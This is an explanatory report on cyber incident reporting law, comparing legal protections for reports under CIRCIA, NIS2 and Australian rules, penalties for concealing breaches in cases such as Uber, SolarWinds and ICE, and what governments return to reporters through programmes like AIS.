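A report that is kept from the public can still be used against the organisation that filed it. A customer who sues over stolen data can ask a judge to make the company hand over its copy, and an official who reads the report may open a case against the company. Lawmakers who want frank reports therefore add legal protections, which come in four kinds that are easy to confuse.

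### Four protections

Suppose the payments company from the earlier example tells CISA that the attackers used a contractor's stolen password, and that the account had no second login check. Each protection stops one use of that report and leaves another route open:

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liability shield | The contractor sues the company for telling CISA about the password | Customers sue over the stolen database |
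| Evidence rule | Customers' lawyers show the report to a jury | They question the engineers and demand the login records |
| Limited-use rule | A regulator uses the report to fine the company for the missing check | The regulator discovers the missing check in its own inspection |
| Privilege rule | Customers argue that the company gave up its right to keep its lawyers' analysis secret by sending it to CISA | They argue that the analysis was never privileged |

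Under American law, attorney-client privilege lets a company refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but the company usually loses that right if it shows them to an outsider. Without a rule preserving privilege for material in reports, a company that sent CISA its lawyers' analysis might have to give that analysis to anyone who sues it.

### What CIRCIA protects

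CIRCIA has all four, in a section of the U.S. Code titled *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*.

The liability shield in the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires courts to dismiss any lawsuit based solely on the submission of a report that complies with the Act and CISA's rule. It would help a company whose report discloses a supplier's failings when their contract forbids it, but lawsuits over the security breach itself can go ahead.

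The evidence rule matters more to most companies. Nobody may use the report in court or before a regulator, or obtain it through discovery, in which each side of an American lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The rule also covers drafts and other records created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. Customers' lawyers could not get an engineer's timeline of the attack if it was written only for CISA, but they probably could if it was also written for the board and the insurer. Read literally, the ban covers every trial, including the hackers' own, so prosecutors could use a report to find evidence but could not show it to the jury.

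The limited-use rule allows federal agencies to use reports only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident. It also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating or penalising a company using information obtained "solely" through its report to CISA. Because of the word "solely", a bank supervisor that learns the same facts from its own reporting form can act on them. Regulators may also draw on the reports when they write general cybersecurity rules.

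The ban on regulatory use has one exception. A regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA may use those reports to regulate them. Companies that avoid duplicate reporting this way therefore lose some protection. The evidence rule has no such exception, so the regulator could apparently use a report as a lead but would have to prove its case with other records.

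Filing a report does not waive any existing privilege or trade secret protection, but it does not create a privilege either.

The U.S. Code extends these protections to voluntary reports to CISA, but not to reports a company must file with anyone else. The payments company's SEC filing is public, so customers' lawyers can quote it in their complaint. CIRCIA does not protect the company's notification to a European data protection authority either. Protecting one report may help a company with many reporting duties only a little, because its other reports will give regulators and customers most of the same facts.

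### Europe and Australia

Under NIS2, the mere act of notification must not increase the organisation's liability. The clause gives no other protection. If the payments company's cloud subsidiary reveals a missing login check in its notification, a fine would punish the missing check rather than the notification, so the clause offers no obvious defence. The authority that receives the notification may also be the one that supervises the company. Countries can go further in their own laws. Germany, for example, does not let authorities use a GDPR breach notification in proceedings to fine the company that filed it, unless the company agrees.

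Australia chose a limited-use rule for information that companies volunteer to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that runs the national cyber security centre. While the bill was before Parliament, ASD's *Introduction of legislative change for Limited Use obligation* (2024) reported that people consulted on it had stressed the need to protect such information. The rule took effect on 30 November 2024 under the Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024*. It covers actual and potential incidents, including newly discovered vulnerabilities. According to the agency's *ASD's role in cyber security for legal practitioners* (2024), it also covers information that lawyers or investigators provide on a victim's behalf.

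ASD may use the information to help the victim and advise others, and may pass it to ministers, other intelligence agencies and law enforcement. But neither ASD nor the recipients may use it to investigate or punish the victim for breaking the law, unless the violation is a crime. Even then, prosecutors cannot use the information as evidence against the victim, except in a case about false information or obstruction. Police could therefore follow a lead from the report but would need other proof. The ban on using the information as evidence also covers civil cases, but not coroners' inquiries or royal commissions. Courts cannot compel ASD's staff to testify about the information.

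The Department of Home Affairs' *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator* describes a similar limited-use rule for the official who coordinates the government's response to major incidents.

| | CIRCIA | Australia's rule for ASD | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over the act of reporting | Barred | No specific clause | Reporting must not increase liability |
| Use as evidence | Barred, including drafts | Barred against the victim, for information a government body holds | Left to national law |
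| Use by regulators | Barred, unless the regulator accepts CISA reports in place of its own | Barred, except for crimes | Left to national law |
| Privilege | Preserved | Preserved, with a few exceptions | Left to national law |
| Covers compulsory reports | Yes | No | Yes |

The Australian evidence rule applies only to information held by a government body, while CIRCIA's rule protects the report itself, wherever the copy is held.

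A larger difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that Australia's rule excludes information that a company provides to meet a legal duty, such as the reporting duties of critical infrastructure operators. Compulsory reports of ransom payments have separate protections in the Cyber Security Act, which the Parliament of Australia (2024) passed at the same time. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) also warns that regulators can still use their own powers to demand the same facts. A victim can therefore talk freely to ASD's engineers, who can use the technical details, while its lawyers prepare a more careful and possibly less candid account for the regulator.

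### Capital One and the unwritten report

A rule that preserves privilege protects only documents that were already privileged. Several American courts have denied privilege to the most informative document, the outside investigator's report on how the attackers got in.

The best-known case began in 2019, when a breach at Capital One, an American bank, exposed the data of 100 million customers. According to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), the bank hired the law firm Debevoise the day after it discovered the breach. Together they hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report described how the attack happened, which defences failed and what the bank should fix. Mandiant sent it first to Debevoise, which shared it with the bank's legal department, its directors and some technical staff.

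Capital One's customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. Documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit are normally protected from discovery, but in June 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report. The bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the prospect of a lawsuit. Managers and technical staff had received it, and Mandiant had already been working for the bank under an earlier contract. Other courts had ruled similarly before, but this ruling worried lawyers more because the bank's law firm, Debevoise, had followed standard practice and still lost.

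To learn how lawyers had reacted, Schwarcz and colleagues, with a fourth researcher, interviewed 69 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes them as 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people from insurance and five others. The team also surveyed the lists of approved firms that 24 cyber insurers published in 2020, and repeated the survey in 2022. To check their findings, the researchers presented the ones on insurance at an online workshop, where participants rejected one of the 12 claims, and sent the lawyers a written summary of the other findings.

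The insurers' lists help explain why lawyers have so much influence. An insured company that discovers an attack usually calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically answers. That firm recommends an investigator and often hires it on the victim's behalf. One law firm, Mullen Coughlin, appeared on 20 insurers' lists in 2022, so an investigator that annoys a firm like that could lose a lot of work.

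All 23 lawyers asked about written reports said they did not always encourage investigators to produce one, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of their cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at most a quarter do now.

Lawyers particularly dislike written recommendations. Suppose an investigator proposes nine improvements and the company makes three. If one of the other six would have prevented the next attack, the list is evidence of negligence. Investigators therefore often give their advice by phone, though one pointed out that this doesn't work well when the advice includes 7,000 internet addresses to block. Victims with good security are also more likely to get a written report, so the cases that others could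 learn most from are the least likely to be documented.

The study cannot show how common these practices are, as its authors acknowledge. Investigators also have their own reasons to resent lawyers' control. But much of the evidence comes from lawyers describing their own conduct, and they had little reason to make it look worse than it was.

Government agencies are affected too. Some lawyers answer regulators' questions only orally, and one regulator had almost stopped asking victims for reports because most no longer had one. Yet a CIRCIA report must cover flaws and defences, the subjects lawyers are most reluctant to see in writing.

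Schwarcz and colleagues argue that CIRCIA does little about this, partly because customers' lawyers could still obtain the shared information in other lawsuits. Their argument overlooks the evidence rule, which protects the report filed with CISA and any drafts written only for CISA. But it holds for the investigator's report, because the company also needs that report to repair its network. CIRCIA even gives a cautious lawyer a reason to have the findings written down solely for CISA and to explain them to the company's own engineers by phone.

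### Do protections shelter negligence?

A company that ignored basic security should pay for the harm it caused, and its incident report may contain the clearest account of what it did wrong. Critics can fairly ask why the law should keep that account from the people whose data was stolen. Supporters of the protection usually reply that companies would not write candid reports without it, and that customers can still sue using the underlying facts.

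Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 negligent companies suffer attacks. Each has a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit to its customers if it stays silent, and a 30% chance if it files a report that can be used against it. Without protection, 40 companies report and 60 stay silent, so customers win 24 cases on average. With complete protection, every company's risk is 20% whether or not it reports, so customers win 20 on average.

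| | Companies that report | Cases customers win |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40 | 24 |
| Protection works well | 90 | 20 |
| Protection barely works | 45 | 20 |

If protection raises the number of reports from 40 to 90, the authorities gain 50 reports and customers lose four cases they would otherwise have won. This seems a good exchange, since one warning may protect many other companies. If the number rises only to 45, customers lose the same four cases for five more reports. Either way, most of the legal pressure to avoid negligence remains, because companies still lose 20 cases.

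The example assumes that customers can prove negligence without the report, which is less certain if investigators write nothing else down. Customers' lawyers can question an engineer under oath, but they may not know what to ask, and the engineer may have left the company or forgotten the details. If the report is protected and there is no other written record, the organisation would have something close to the immunity that critics fear.

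Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation and requiring companies to disclose the facts separately. Companies would get a new legal privilege for their response to an attack, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and would keep it if they shared their findings with insurers or regulators. The privilege would exclude security work done before the attack, because Schwarcz and colleagues found little sign in their interviews that fear of lawsuits deters such work. In return, companies would have to disclose standardised facts about the breach or preserve evidence such as server logs for use in court.

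The payment card industry already requires something similar. After a breach of card data, a certified investigator must examine it and share the findings with the industry's standards body. Target, an American retailer, ran two investigations after a breach in 2013. It accepted that customers could obtain the one for the card industry but kept the one for its lawyers private. None of the lawyers interviewed ran two investigations mainly to protect privilege, chiefly because they thought it too expensive and unnecessary. Making separate evidence collection compulsory could burden small companies unless software automated most of it. Still, this requirement would answer the negligence objection better than CIRCIA does, because CIRCIA lets customers obtain the underlying facts but doesn't ensure that anyone records them.

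### Do protections increase reporting?

There seems to be no controlled study of whether these protections increase reporting. The most direct before-and-after comparison is from Australia, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate their effect. ASD's reporting year runs from July to June, so 2025–26 was the first full year under the limited-use rule. The agency responded to 1,524 incidents that year, up 21.6% from 1,253, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* that ASD thought an increase of about 20% in the attacks it saw probably reflected better awareness and "reporting culture".

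The extra 271 incidents could easily have other causes. ASD sent nearly 80% more warnings about possible attacks than the year before, and its tip-offs helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. A single alert about flaws in cPanel, a program for managing websites, led to more than 60. ASD's tip-offs may have uncovered many incidents the year before too, so these figures don't show how much of the increase is due to tip-offs. Critical infrastructure and businesses with a turnover above A$3 million also had to start reporting ransom payments in May 2025, according to IDM's *Enterprise Cyber Incident Costs Surge 219% in 2025 says ACSC*. There may also have been more attacks.

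Fear of legal consequences seems to be only part of why organisations don't report incidents. Australian federal bodies have less to fear from fines and customers' lawsuits than companies do. Yet in 2024–25, only 35% of them told ASD about at least half of the incidents they observed, up from 32% a year earlier, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. In the United States, the lapses in the 2015 information-sharing act's protections seem to have had little effect on sharing.

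The strongest evidence that protections could help is indirect. Lawyers changed what investigators wrote down after one court ruling, so a reliable protection might persuade them to reverse that change. But the same interviews suggest that they would be slow to trust it. Many lawyers believed they could show an insurer an investigator's report without losing privilege, but still refused because no court had settled the question. CIRCIA's protections will also be untested in court when the first compulsory reports fall due, and cautious lawyers may leave detail out of those reports until a judge has enforced the evidence rule.

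## What happens to those who conceal an incident or fail to report it?

Legal protections encourage companies to report incidents, but a company that finds an intruder in its network can often keep the matter quiet. A reporting law therefore also depends on penalties for companies that are found to have stayed silent.

### When silence pays

A company that considers only money will report an incident if:

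cost of reporting < chance of being caught × added cost of being caught

The cost of reporting includes lawyers' fees, lost customers and any penalty for weak security that the report reveals. The added cost of being caught is everything the company loses if someone discovers that it didn't report the incident.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million. If it stays silent and the authorities find out, it loses the same $2 million, plus a $3 million fine for concealment and another $2 million in lost customer trust, for a total of $7 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, silence costs $1.4 million on average, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the company stays silent. The table shows three ways to change that decision.

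| Change | Cost of reporting | Chance of being caught | Cost if caught | Average cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2m | 20% | $7m | $1.4m | Stay silent |
| Fine rises to $9m | $2m | 20% | $13m | $2.6m | Report |
| Authorities catch more | $2m | 30% | $7m | $2.1m | Report |
| Reporting costs half as much | $1m | 20% | $6m | $1.2m | Report |

Doubling the fine to $6 million would only make reporting and staying silent equally costly. Catching three in ten silent companies instead of two would make reporting slightly cheaper than silence, and so would halving the cost of a report. Confidentiality and liability shields are meant to reduce that cost.

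Authorities know least about the chance of being caught, because nobody counts the incidents that are successfully concealed. Researchers have to infer how many there are. Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten try to do this for breaches that American companies did not report in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*.

### Fines that fall on the ignorant

Some companies fail to report an incident because they never noticed it. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015 workshop paper; 2016 journal article) models this problem. In the model, a regulator audits firms and fines any with an unreported breach, while firms decide how much to spend on security and whether to report. A breach at one firm can spread to others, reporting costs money, detection tools miss some attacks, and the authority uses reports to advise other firms, with varying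 success.

Laube and Böhme model audits that can find an unreported breach but cannot show whether the firm hid it or missed it. They conclude that it may be difficult to set fines that leave society better off, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the reports reduce losses.

A simpler, invented example helps show why. Suppose 100 companies suffer a breach and 60 of them notice. Reporting costs $2 million, audits reach one company in five, and the fine is $15 million. Staying silent would cost a company $3 million on average, which is more than reporting costs, so all 60 report. The audits also find breaches at eight of the other 40 companies, which are fined a total of $120 million. Because the fine led every company that knew of its breach to report, it falls only on companies that didn't know and so hid nothing.

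Companies can respond by looking harder for intruders, which is part of what governments want. But a companion paper by the same researchers, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), finds that firms that must report spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

Real investigators can do better than the model's auditors, because they can read emails and question staff. A law can also make knowledge part of the offence. Under CIRCIA, for example, an organisation hasn't missed a deadline if it didn't notice the incident. But a company can then stay ignorant by not looking for incidents, so regulators need separate security rules to deal with that.

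### Why lateness needs a smaller penalty than lying

Suppose the company in the first example faces the $9 million fine and means to report, but misses the deadline by two days. If the law fines late reports as heavily as concealment, reporting costs a certain $11 million, while silence costs $2.6 million on average, so the company doesn't report at all. With a late fee of $100,000 instead, reporting would cost $2.1 million and would again be cheaper than silence.

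CIRCIA follows this logic closely. If CISA has reason to believe that a covered entity has failed to report, perhaps because the attack is in the news, it can ask for the information. An organisation that answers gets the same legal protections as if it had reported on its own. If it doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can subpoena the information. If it ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

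The subpoena also weakens the ban on regulatory use, because CISA may pass what it learns from a subpoena to prosecutors or a regulator if the facts might justify a case. That gives a reluctant company a good reason to answer the first request. But the statute sets no fine for missing the original deadline, so a company can stay silent unless CISA asks, and then answer with little legal risk. State and local governments are exempt from the whole procedure, though many run water systems and hospitals.

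For knowingly false reports, CISA's proposal points to the general federal law on false statements to the government, which carries up to five years in prison.

NIS2 relies on fines. For breaking its security or reporting rules, each country must allow fines of at least these amounts:

| Type of organisation | Maximum fine under national law must be at least | For a company with €2 billion in turnover |
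|---|---|---|
| Essential | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €40 million |
| Important | €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €28 million |

Countries may also impose repeated penalties on a company until it complies. If a data protection authority has already fined a company under GDPR, the NIS2 authority cannot fine it again for the same conduct. A 20% chance of a €40 million fine would outweigh the cost of most reports, but companies look at the fines regulators impose, which are usually far below the maximum.

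### Uber's payment to the hackers

The best-known prosecution for concealment concerned Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The federal appeals court decision in his case, *USA v. Sullivan* (Ninth Circuit, 2025), sets out the facts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach, and Sullivan had testified to it about the company's encryption, when hackers got in by much the same route in October 2016. They downloaded the unencrypted names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

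Nobody at Uber told the FTC. The company paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting flaws. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as research and left out that they had taken anything. Sullivan helped draft the agreement and also approved new statements telling the FTC that such data was encrypted. When Uber appointed a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the American states.

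In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. The judge sentenced him in 2023 to three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that withholding information is obstruction only if the person had a duty to disclose it, and that any such duty was Uber's. The Ninth Circuit did not settle that question. Nobody disputed that Uber had a duty, and the court reasoned that if the jury found that Sullivan had withheld information to influence the FTC, it must also have found that he caused Uber to break that duty. Sullivan also argued that the non-disclosure agreement had retroactively made the hackers' access lawful. The court answered that permission must exist at the time of access.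 Otherwise, it warned, thieves could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on retroactive permission as part of the deal.

The court affirmed both convictions in March 2025 and refused a rehearing in November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

The case is narrower than many security officers feared. During an open federal investigation, Sullivan approved statements that the breach had shown to be wrong and helped write a misleading contract. Misprision requires an active step to conceal a crime, so missing a reporting deadline would not be enough on its own.

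### SolarWinds and four companies caught up in the attack

In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, seeking to hold him responsible for what the company told investors. It accused them of overstating the company's security practices in a published statement and of playing down the Russian intrusion after they learned of it. According to Jenner & Block's *The SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO With Fraud*, the SEC alleged that the first filing about the attack did not disclose that intruders had already used the flaw against customers.

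In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds, including those about the company's filings after the attack. He thought the claims about the filings relied on hindsight. The company had filed within days of discovering the attack. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) describes the surviving claims as a narrow set of fraud claims. They concerned the security statement, which the company had published on its website long before anyone discovered the intrusion.

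The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle. On 20 November, the SEC instead dropped the case permanently, and SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees, according to Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds*. The SEC (2025) said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether Brown had misled investors. The 2024 ruling offers some reassurance to companies that file an honest but incomplete first account, though it does not bind other judges.

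Four technology companies affected by the same attack settled with the SEC in October 2024. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* divides the charges into two kinds. Unisys and Check Point kept describing intrusions in general or hypothetical terms after they knew they had suffered one. Avaya and Mimecast disclosed an intrusion but left out details that the SEC thought investors needed. Avaya, for example, mentioned a limited number of emails but not the files the intruder had accessed. The SEC charged negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive.

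The penalties ranged from $990,000 to $4 million, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented, accusing their colleagues of second-guessing the companies in hindsight and relying on immaterial details. Their objection is stronger for the missing details than for the hypothetical wording, because a company can make an honest mistake about which facts to include, but it knows whether the attack it calls a risk has already happened.

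### Four days at the owner of the New York Stock Exchange

Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) paid more than any of those four companies for an incident that did no known damage. ICE owns the New York Stock Exchange and other markets that must follow Regulation SCI, the SEC's rules for important trading systems. These markets must tell the SEC immediately once they have a reasonable basis to conclude that an intrusion has occurred, and send written details within 24 hours. If they can reasonably estimate right away that the effect is minimal, they may include the intrusion in a quarterly report instead.

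The SEC's *In the Matter of Intercontinental Exchange Inc* (2024) reconstructs the delay:

- On Thursday 15 April 2021, another company warned ICE about a possible compromise of a remote-access device. ICE's security team gave the matter the lowest of five severity ratings.
- On Friday afternoon, the team found malicious code on the device and raised the rating to medium.
- On Tuesday 20 April, the team concluded that the intruder had got no further than the device. Only then did the exchanges' legal and compliance staff hear of it, and they classed the effect as minimal.

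Under ICE's written plan, any intrusion might need immediate reporting, whatever its rating. But ICE's automatic alerts reached compliance staff at the exchanges only for incidents rated high or critical, so the people who knew about the intrusion did not tell those who had to report it.

If the exchanges had reached Tuesday's conclusion on Friday, they would have owed the SEC only the quarterly report. Instead, ICE paid $10 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2024) said that several reports of the same flaw could let it act quickly to protect markets. Its staff had to contact ICE themselves while looking into similar flaws elsewhere. The SEC also said the penalty reflected earlier violations by several of the exchanges. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Peirce and Uyeda called the sum an overreaction to a single minimal incident.

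The SEC was right to want the call on Friday, since one exchange cannot know whether others have the same problem. But nothing in the order suggests that ICE was hiding the intrusion, and a simple change to its alert list would probably have prevented the delay. Late reports often have procedural causes like this one. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, lists another, the gap between what a forensic investigation produces and what must go on the legal form.

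### Late reports in Europe and South Korea

European data protection authorities have generally imposed smaller fines for late reporting. Booking.com learned in January 2019 that criminals had obtained the data of more than 4,000 customers, including some card details, and reported it 22 days late. The Dutch authority fined it €475,000. In 2020, the Irish authority fined Twitter €450,000 for a late and poorly documented report. Twitter's American parent had known about the problem for days before telling the Irish subsidiary that had to report it, much as ICE's security team had left the exchanges uninformed. Both fines were near the bottom of the range, since GDPR allows up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for such failures.

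South Korea requires companies to report intrusions to the government within 24 hours. In April 2025, the country's largest mobile operator, SK Telecom, took about 41 hours to report an attack that exposed the SIM data of about 23 million users. The data protection regulator fined the company 134.8 billion won (about $97 million) for failing to protect the data and 9.6 million won (about $7,000) for telling customers late.

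The difference between those sums gives companies an incentive to conceal attacks. The large fine is for weak security, which a report helps to reveal, so reporting makes that fine more likely. The maximum fine for not reporting an intrusion to the government at the time was 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company that expected a $97 million security fine, plus only $20,000 if it was caught staying silent, would expect to pay less by concealing the attack even if it had a 99% chance of being caught.

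Government investigators reported in November 2025 that KT, a rival operator, had found malware on 43 servers between March and July 2024 and dealt with it without telling the authorities. They discovered this while investigating a later fraud in which criminals used illegal miniature base stations to charge purchases to KT customers. The government also asked police to investigate whether KT had given false information about when it discarded some servers. The law gave KT little reason to come forward, though nobody outside the company can know whether the small fine influenced its decision. One remedy is to reduce the security fine only for companies that report promptly.

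### Should security officers be personally liable?

A fine on the company may not influence the person who decides whether to report, whereas personal liability affects that person directly. A security chief who thinks that admitting a breach will end their career may prefer to hide it and accept a small chance of exposure in three years, when they might work elsewhere, even if the delay will cost their employer far more.

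Sullivan argued that the ruling could expose security chiefs to prison for how they handle attacks, MLex reports. In the SolarWinds case, the SEC used Brown's warnings against him, including his statement in a 2018 presentation that the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state." Industry leaders feared that such cases would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. An officer who doesn't document weaknesses is safer in court, but the company is less likely to fix them.

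There is little direct evidence that security officers have become more defensive. But the fear is plausible, because after the Capital One ruling lawyers changed what investigators wrote. The fear applies much more to the SolarWinds case than to Uber's. An officer can avoid Sullivan's crimes at Uber by not lying to investigators or disguising a theft as research, and punishing that conduct gives nobody a reason to stop documenting weaknesses. But when a prosecutor treats an internal warning as proof of fraud, the officer who warned colleagues can end up worse off than one who never looked for weaknesses.

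NIS2 places much of its personal liability on senior managers, who control the security budget. They must approve and oversee the company's security measures, and if an essential entity ignores orders to fix its failings, authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily barred from managing it. This seems fairer than blaming a security officer whose requests for money the board refused. The right person to punish for a false statement is whoever made it, whatever their job. A modest fine on the company is enough for an honest late report, because the delay may have started with an alert sent to the wrong list of people, as it did at ICE.

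## Do governments return useful information to those who report?

Penalties discourage organisations from withholding reports, but organisations have a better reason to report if they get something useful back. Governments can help the victim directly, for example by telling a hospital how to remove an intruder from its network. They can also warn the attacker's other possible targets. Months later, they can publish lessons and statistics.

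Only direct help rewards the organisation that reported. Warnings may prevent many attacks, but a good warning goes to everyone at risk, whether or not they report, so warnings do little to solve the free-rider problem.

### Four tests

A warning to a water utility is useful if it is:

- timely, so that the utility can still act on it
- specific about the product, address or method to look for
- new to the utility, whose security supplier may already have told it
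- usable without a security clearance, the official permission to read secret material.

A warning that fails any one of the four tests may be worthless. For example, a secret warning does not help an engineer who isn't allowed to read it. If warnings passed each test 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about 24% would pass all four.

### What the law requires

NIS2 requires the authority or national response team to answer an early warning without undue delay, and within 24 hours where possible. The answer must include initial feedback on the incident and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage. The response team must also give further technical support on request. ENISA lists the duty to give feedback among the changes NIS2 introduced.

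The early warning can be so brief that the team may have little to offer on the first day beyond a standard checklist, unless the victim volunteers more detail.

CIRCIA's duties, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, mostly benefit others:

| What CISA must do | When | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Check reports of ongoing threats for details it can share anonymously, with advice on defence | Immediately | Other organisations |
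| Give the information to the relevant federal agencies | Within 24 hours | Those agencies |
| Review significant incidents and circulate ways to prevent similar ones | No deadline | Other organisations |
| Publish anonymised findings and recommendations | Every quarter | Everyone |
| Brief congressional leaders on trends and on known uses of the reports | Every month | Congress |

None of these duties requires CISA to advise the organisation that reported. CISA may choose to help, but an American hospital would have no right to the kind of answer a European hospital can expect.

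### A feed of ten million indicators

The longest record of how well CISA passes information on comes from a voluntary programme, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). CISA created AIS in 2016 under the 2015 information-sharing act. Participants send in technical traces of attacks, such as malicious internet addresses, and the system forwards them to the other participants in real time without naming the source. Joining is free. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the internal watchdog of CISA's parent department, gives these figures:

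| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Single contributors caused the largest swings in the total number of indicators shared. The total collapsed in 2022 because a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing, citing unspecified security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The Record reported that participation had also fallen, partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The total recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on its customers' data.

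That platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in a separate federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, which suggests that the total counts the same indicators twice. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million.

Agencies did not necessarily use more cyber threat indicators when more were available. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews of seven federal departments and agencies, gives the Justice Department as an example. The department received about 184,000 indicators from the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program in 2023 and 123,000 in 2024, although the total available had grown almost tenfold.

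Complaints about quality began while the programme was still growing. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of its information in 2019 and 2020. The Commerce Department told the later interagency review that many AIS indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. For example, a criminal may rent a server for a week, and a florist may have the same internet address a month later. A bank that receives the address without a date cannot tell whether the criminal still uses it, and may block a legitimate customer.

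Recipients also told CISA that they had more trouble picking out what mattered to their sector than handling the volume of indicators. CISA now scores each indicator so that recipients can filter out the weaker ones.

The reviews differ on how quickly CISA shares information. CISA's watchdog checked 34 indicators and found that CISA had shared them in good time. But the Treasury's security operations centre said CISA's information reached it weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Both can be right, because CISA can forward an indicator within seconds of receiving it but receive it months after the attack. The centre also got CISA's data through AlienVault, a service that combines many threat feeds, which may have added to the delay. Another Treasury office said it received adequate information in time.

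Little is known about what the other participants do with the feed. The watchdog asked 135 of them for their views, and only ten replied, all private organisations that found AIS useful. But participants who value the system are probably more likely to answer questions about it, so the ten replies are weak evidence of what the other 125 think.

Running AIS costs about $1 million a month, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. The cost per user is lower because some agencies receive the data indirectly. CISA agreed to assess whether AIS is worth keeping if the 2015 act expires for good.

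### Warnings before the ransomware

CISA has had more success with a much smaller programme, the Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative. Suppose a security researcher sees a computer contacting a ransomware group's server. The researcher tells CISA, which works out that the computer belongs to a school district and warns the district before the group encrypts its files.

The programme began in late 2022. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. By August 2025, the total had reached 4,300. The recipients in 2023 included more than 150 healthcare organisations, and CISA shared 294 of that year's warnings with 27 partner countries.

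These warnings do well on all four tests. They concern the recipient's own network, usually contain information the recipient doesn't have, and require no clearance. DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that CISA sends most of them on the day it receives the tip, and can send one in under an hour. Some attackers take full control of a network within eight or nine minutes of getting in, so even a fast warning may come too late to prevent that. It can still help if the attackers spend hours or days exploring the network and copying files before encrypting anything.

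David Stern, the CISA employee who sent the warnings, said the agency estimated that the warnings had prevented more than $9 billion in economic damage. That is about $2.1 million per warning. To check the estimate, an outsider would need to know how many recipients acted in time and how many would otherwise have suffered an attack. But even a tenth of that amount would be a very large return on a programme with one person sending the warnings.

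The programme is weaker evidence for mandatory reporting, because its tips come from researchers, security companies, internet infrastructure operators and intelligence agencies. Victims usually report after an attack has succeeded, and they seldom know who will be attacked next. But if a victim's report identifies the server the attackers used, researchers can look for other networks contacting it.

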